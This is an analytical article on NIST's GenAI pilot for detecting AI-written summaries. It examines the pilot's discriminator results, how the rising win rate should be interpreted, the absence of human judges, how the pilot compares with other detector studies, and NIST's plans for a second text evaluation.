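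The most consistent discriminator in the published tables is submission 409, from team b3cd9. (The results table mistakenly lists it as a generator, as it does 397.) It had an AUC of at least 0.9969 against GPT-4 and 25 of the teams' 48 generator submissions. Its BrierN was 0.0062, so it gave at most four of the 180 human summaries a score of 0.5 or more.

### Did the discriminators improve?

AUC values moved closer to 1 from round to round. Iyer and colleagues read this as a sign that the systems generally got better, although the test sets differed. They left comparisons of individual submissions and topics to a later publication.

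The best evidence for their view also comes from b3cd9, which made one submission per round and so had little leaderboard feedback to tune on. Against the same model, GPT-4, its AUC rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third, and its BrierN fell from 0.074 to 0.0062. But this is only one team, and it stands out because it did well.

The overall win rate is much harder to interpret, partly because a few teams made most of the submissions.

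| Discriminator team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18126 | 8 | 47 | 92 |
| 804fe | 14 | 37 | 30 |
| 29d48 | 1 | 42 | 28 |
| 6655b | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 87a8c | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| b3cd9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9de37 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6fc49 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 993ad | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0dea0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| d718e | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 137 | 161 |

Team 18126 made 57% of the third-round submissions. If its systems won 91% of their contests and the other teams' systems stayed at the second-round rate of 56%, the overall rate would be 76%. The published rise could therefore come largely from one team.

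Pooling also counts near-copies of a system separately. Team 6655b's submissions 435 to 438 have identical AUC and BrierT values against two different generator submissions, so they were probably minor variations on one system. They account for eight of the 27 pairs that the report lists as the generators' clearest successes in the third round.

Other contests avoid this problem by ranking teams. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*, a contest in detecting AI-written text, lists each team once on the final leaderboard for its main detection task, using the team's best system. This favours teams that try many versions, since the best of 92 attempts will tend to beat the best of two, but it stops one team from dominating the average.

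The win rate could also have risen because weak teams dropped out, though the evidence for this is mixed. Team 993ad, which left after the first round, had a submission with an AUC of only 0.478 against GPT-4. But 0dea0, which left at the same time, had a submission that scored 0.985, and 9de37, which left after the second round, had reached 0.987.

The discriminators' opponents also changed, because the third test set added 21 new generator submissions to the 27 old ones and the two baselines. If every contest counted equally and discriminators beat all the new submissions, they would have needed to win only 59% of the other contests to reach 76% overall. Easier opponents could explain nearly all of the rise from 56%.

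Some evidence suggests that the new generator submissions were easier to detect. The appendix lists 20 of the 21 new submissions, and 17 of those came from one generator team, 87a8c. Discriminator submission 409 had near-perfect results against 12 of these 17, but against only one of the team's 12 older submissions. The team's summaries seem to have become easier to detect, at least for this discriminator.

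Repeated leaderboard feedback is another possible cause, because the third test set contained all 530 summaries from the second. A team could have used its scores to tune its system to those summaries without getting better at detecting new texts.

The daily submission limit should have slowed this down, but NIST's *GenAI T2T Discriminators Evalplan* (2024) set it for "each participant" without specifying whether that meant a team, a user or a system. For the second round of its pilot on computer code, NIST allowed ten submissions per 24 hours "per team".

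Some submissions were not serious attempts. Lee and Iyer said NIST would have to remove entries like the one that scored every summary 1 before drawing conclusions. Even a few such entries could greatly affect the results of the first round, which was small. If four of its 50 submissions were not serious and lost both their contests, removing them would raise the discriminators' win rate from 52% to 56.5%, slightly above the unadjusted figure for the second round.

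NIST could test for improvement more directly by comparing each returning team's existing scores on the 104 summaries of the first test set, which are also in the other two. This would hold the generators and the human texts constant, though it would not remove the effect of repeated feedback. Some discriminators probably improved, but the rise from 52% to 76% does not measure by how much.

### NIST's own cautions

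Lee and Iyer told the workshop that their figures were only descriptive statistics, and that serious inferences would require attention to uncertainty. The test sets were small enough for this to matter. If a discriminator wrongly flagged none of the 180 human summaries, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That calculation assumes a random sample of human writing, which these summaries were not, since ten assessors wrote all of them for the same task.

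The slides also include a warning that the pilot's results apply to real uses only as far as the test sets resemble them. Iyer and colleagues list the restriction to summaries as a limitation, and say that conversation, creative writing and technical documentation might give different results. They add that some discriminators may be biased towards particular language patterns in the human summaries.

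The shortage of frontier developers, which Lee and Iyer listed as a challenge, limits the findings about generators. NIST identifies only its own baseline models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both well behind the best available by the time the report appeared. Iyer and colleagues do not say which models the teams used, so readers can't trace a low detection rate for one team's summaries to a particular model, prompt or editing method.

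### The missing human judges

At its July 2024 webinar, NIST presented a parallel comparison of people and AI as one of the program's unique features. People would take part through surveys, as writers and as judges of who had written a text, and NIST would compare their performance with the AI systems'. The agency's acknowledgements named a developer for the survey website.

The June 2025 report gives no results for human judges, although its stated main interest includes the ability of both people and algorithms to recognise AI summaries. NIST has not explained the omission.

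The pilot had no human judges, so it cannot show whether a summary that fooled the discriminators would also fool a reader, or whether an AUC of 0.9 is better or worse than an attentive person could achieve. Iyer and colleagues write in their abstract that AI summaries "increasingly resemble human writing", but none of their results measures such a trend. If the discriminators' rising win rate is evidence of any trend in resemblance, it suggests that the summaries came to resemble human writing less.

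### How other studies compare

Two months after NIST's report, Jabarian and Imas (2025) published much better figures for detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one based on RoBERTa. They used 1,992 passages in six genres: news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The AI passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

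Pangram had false positive and false negative rates of essentially zero on medium and long passages. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much of the AI text. Its false negative rate stayed low when Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection, but GPTZero and OriginalityAI were vulnerable to it. They judged the RoBERTa detector unsuitable for high-stakes uses.

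These results are compatible with a win rate of 76%, because the two studies measured different things. Jabarian and Imas tested four finished detectors, while NIST pooled every valid upload, including experiments and failures. NIST's generator teams were trying to evade detection, whereas most of the AI passages that Jabarian and Imas used were not designed to do so. They also used the correct labels to set the cutoffs for their main results, choosing the one that gave each detector the widest gap between its true and false positive rates, although Pangram's results held up with preset cutoffs too.

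The pilot was also too small to verify a false positive limit as strict as 0.5%. One false positive among 180 human summaries is a rate of 0.56%. A test would need about 600 human texts with no false positives to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 0.5%.

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* is closer to NIST's design because one group of participants builds detectors while another, in a partner contest, tries to evade them. The organisers told language models to imitate particular human authors and said the test set would contain surprises, such as text from unfamiliar models. Participants submit software, which runs without internet access, and the official measures include false positive and false negative rates.

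Those rates are worth reporting alongside AUC because a detector with an excellent AUC can still make too many false accusations for a school or an employer. The scores in PAN's example results file, for instance, match those of its simplest word-based baseline on the validation data, with an AUC of 0.996. If the file's error table follows the usual order, the same system wrongly flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts, or about 5%. The validation texts are similar to the training data, so this rate is weak evidence of how the system would perform on new writing.

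### The next text challenge

NIST (2025) published the plan for a second text evaluation in September 2025, and NIST revised it in February 2026. Three changes stand out.

The first is a new kind of participant, the prompter. Prompter teams write instructions for the generators, one set to produce accurate text and another to produce misleading text that the public would believe. NIST says it asks for misleading text because it can help train detectors to recognise such text. Each generator team must also register as a prompter and submit its own prompts.

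The second change is that generator and discriminator teams submit their software instead of its output. They package it as a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and NIST runs it on its own servers. Discriminator teams never receive the test set, so they cannot read the texts or train on them. In the pilot, only the rules prevented them from doing so.

With the software, NIST could also run a first-phase discriminator on second-phase texts, which would help distinguish improvement in the systems from a change to easier opponents. The plan does not include this test. Participants could still tune their systems through repeated submissions, but NIST intends to cap the number of submissions.

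The third addition is believability scores. Besides estimating whether AI wrote a text, a discriminator must predict what share of the public would believe the text's main message. NIST plans to check these predictions against the judgments of real readers. Those readers would judge whether they believe a text, not who wrote it, so the evaluation would still lack the comparison promised in 2024.

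NIST also plans to use unmodified GPT, Claude and Gemini models as baselines, which partly makes up for the lack of frontier developers in the pilot. Teams that use such models must add something substantial, such as further training or a system for retrieving information. They may use only models from US organisations, but an adversary would not be bound by that rule, so the challenge may miss some of the generators that matter for national security.

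The plan has other weaknesses. It still treats every text as either human or AI-written, and it measures detection by AUC and the Brier score, with no false positive rate at a fixed cutoff. NIST's documents are also inconsistent about the generators' goal. In the February 2026 plan, the goal is an AUC close to 0.5, but on the NIST task page and in the September 2025 plan, any lower AUC is also a success.

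The challenge is running late. NIST first planned the evaluation for April to June 2026, then moved it to two phases between July and October. The task page now lists a trial run for September and October and gives the dates of both phases as "TBD". In late October 2026, the NIST program page still listed submissions for the trial run as "available soon", so results before 2027 are unlikely.
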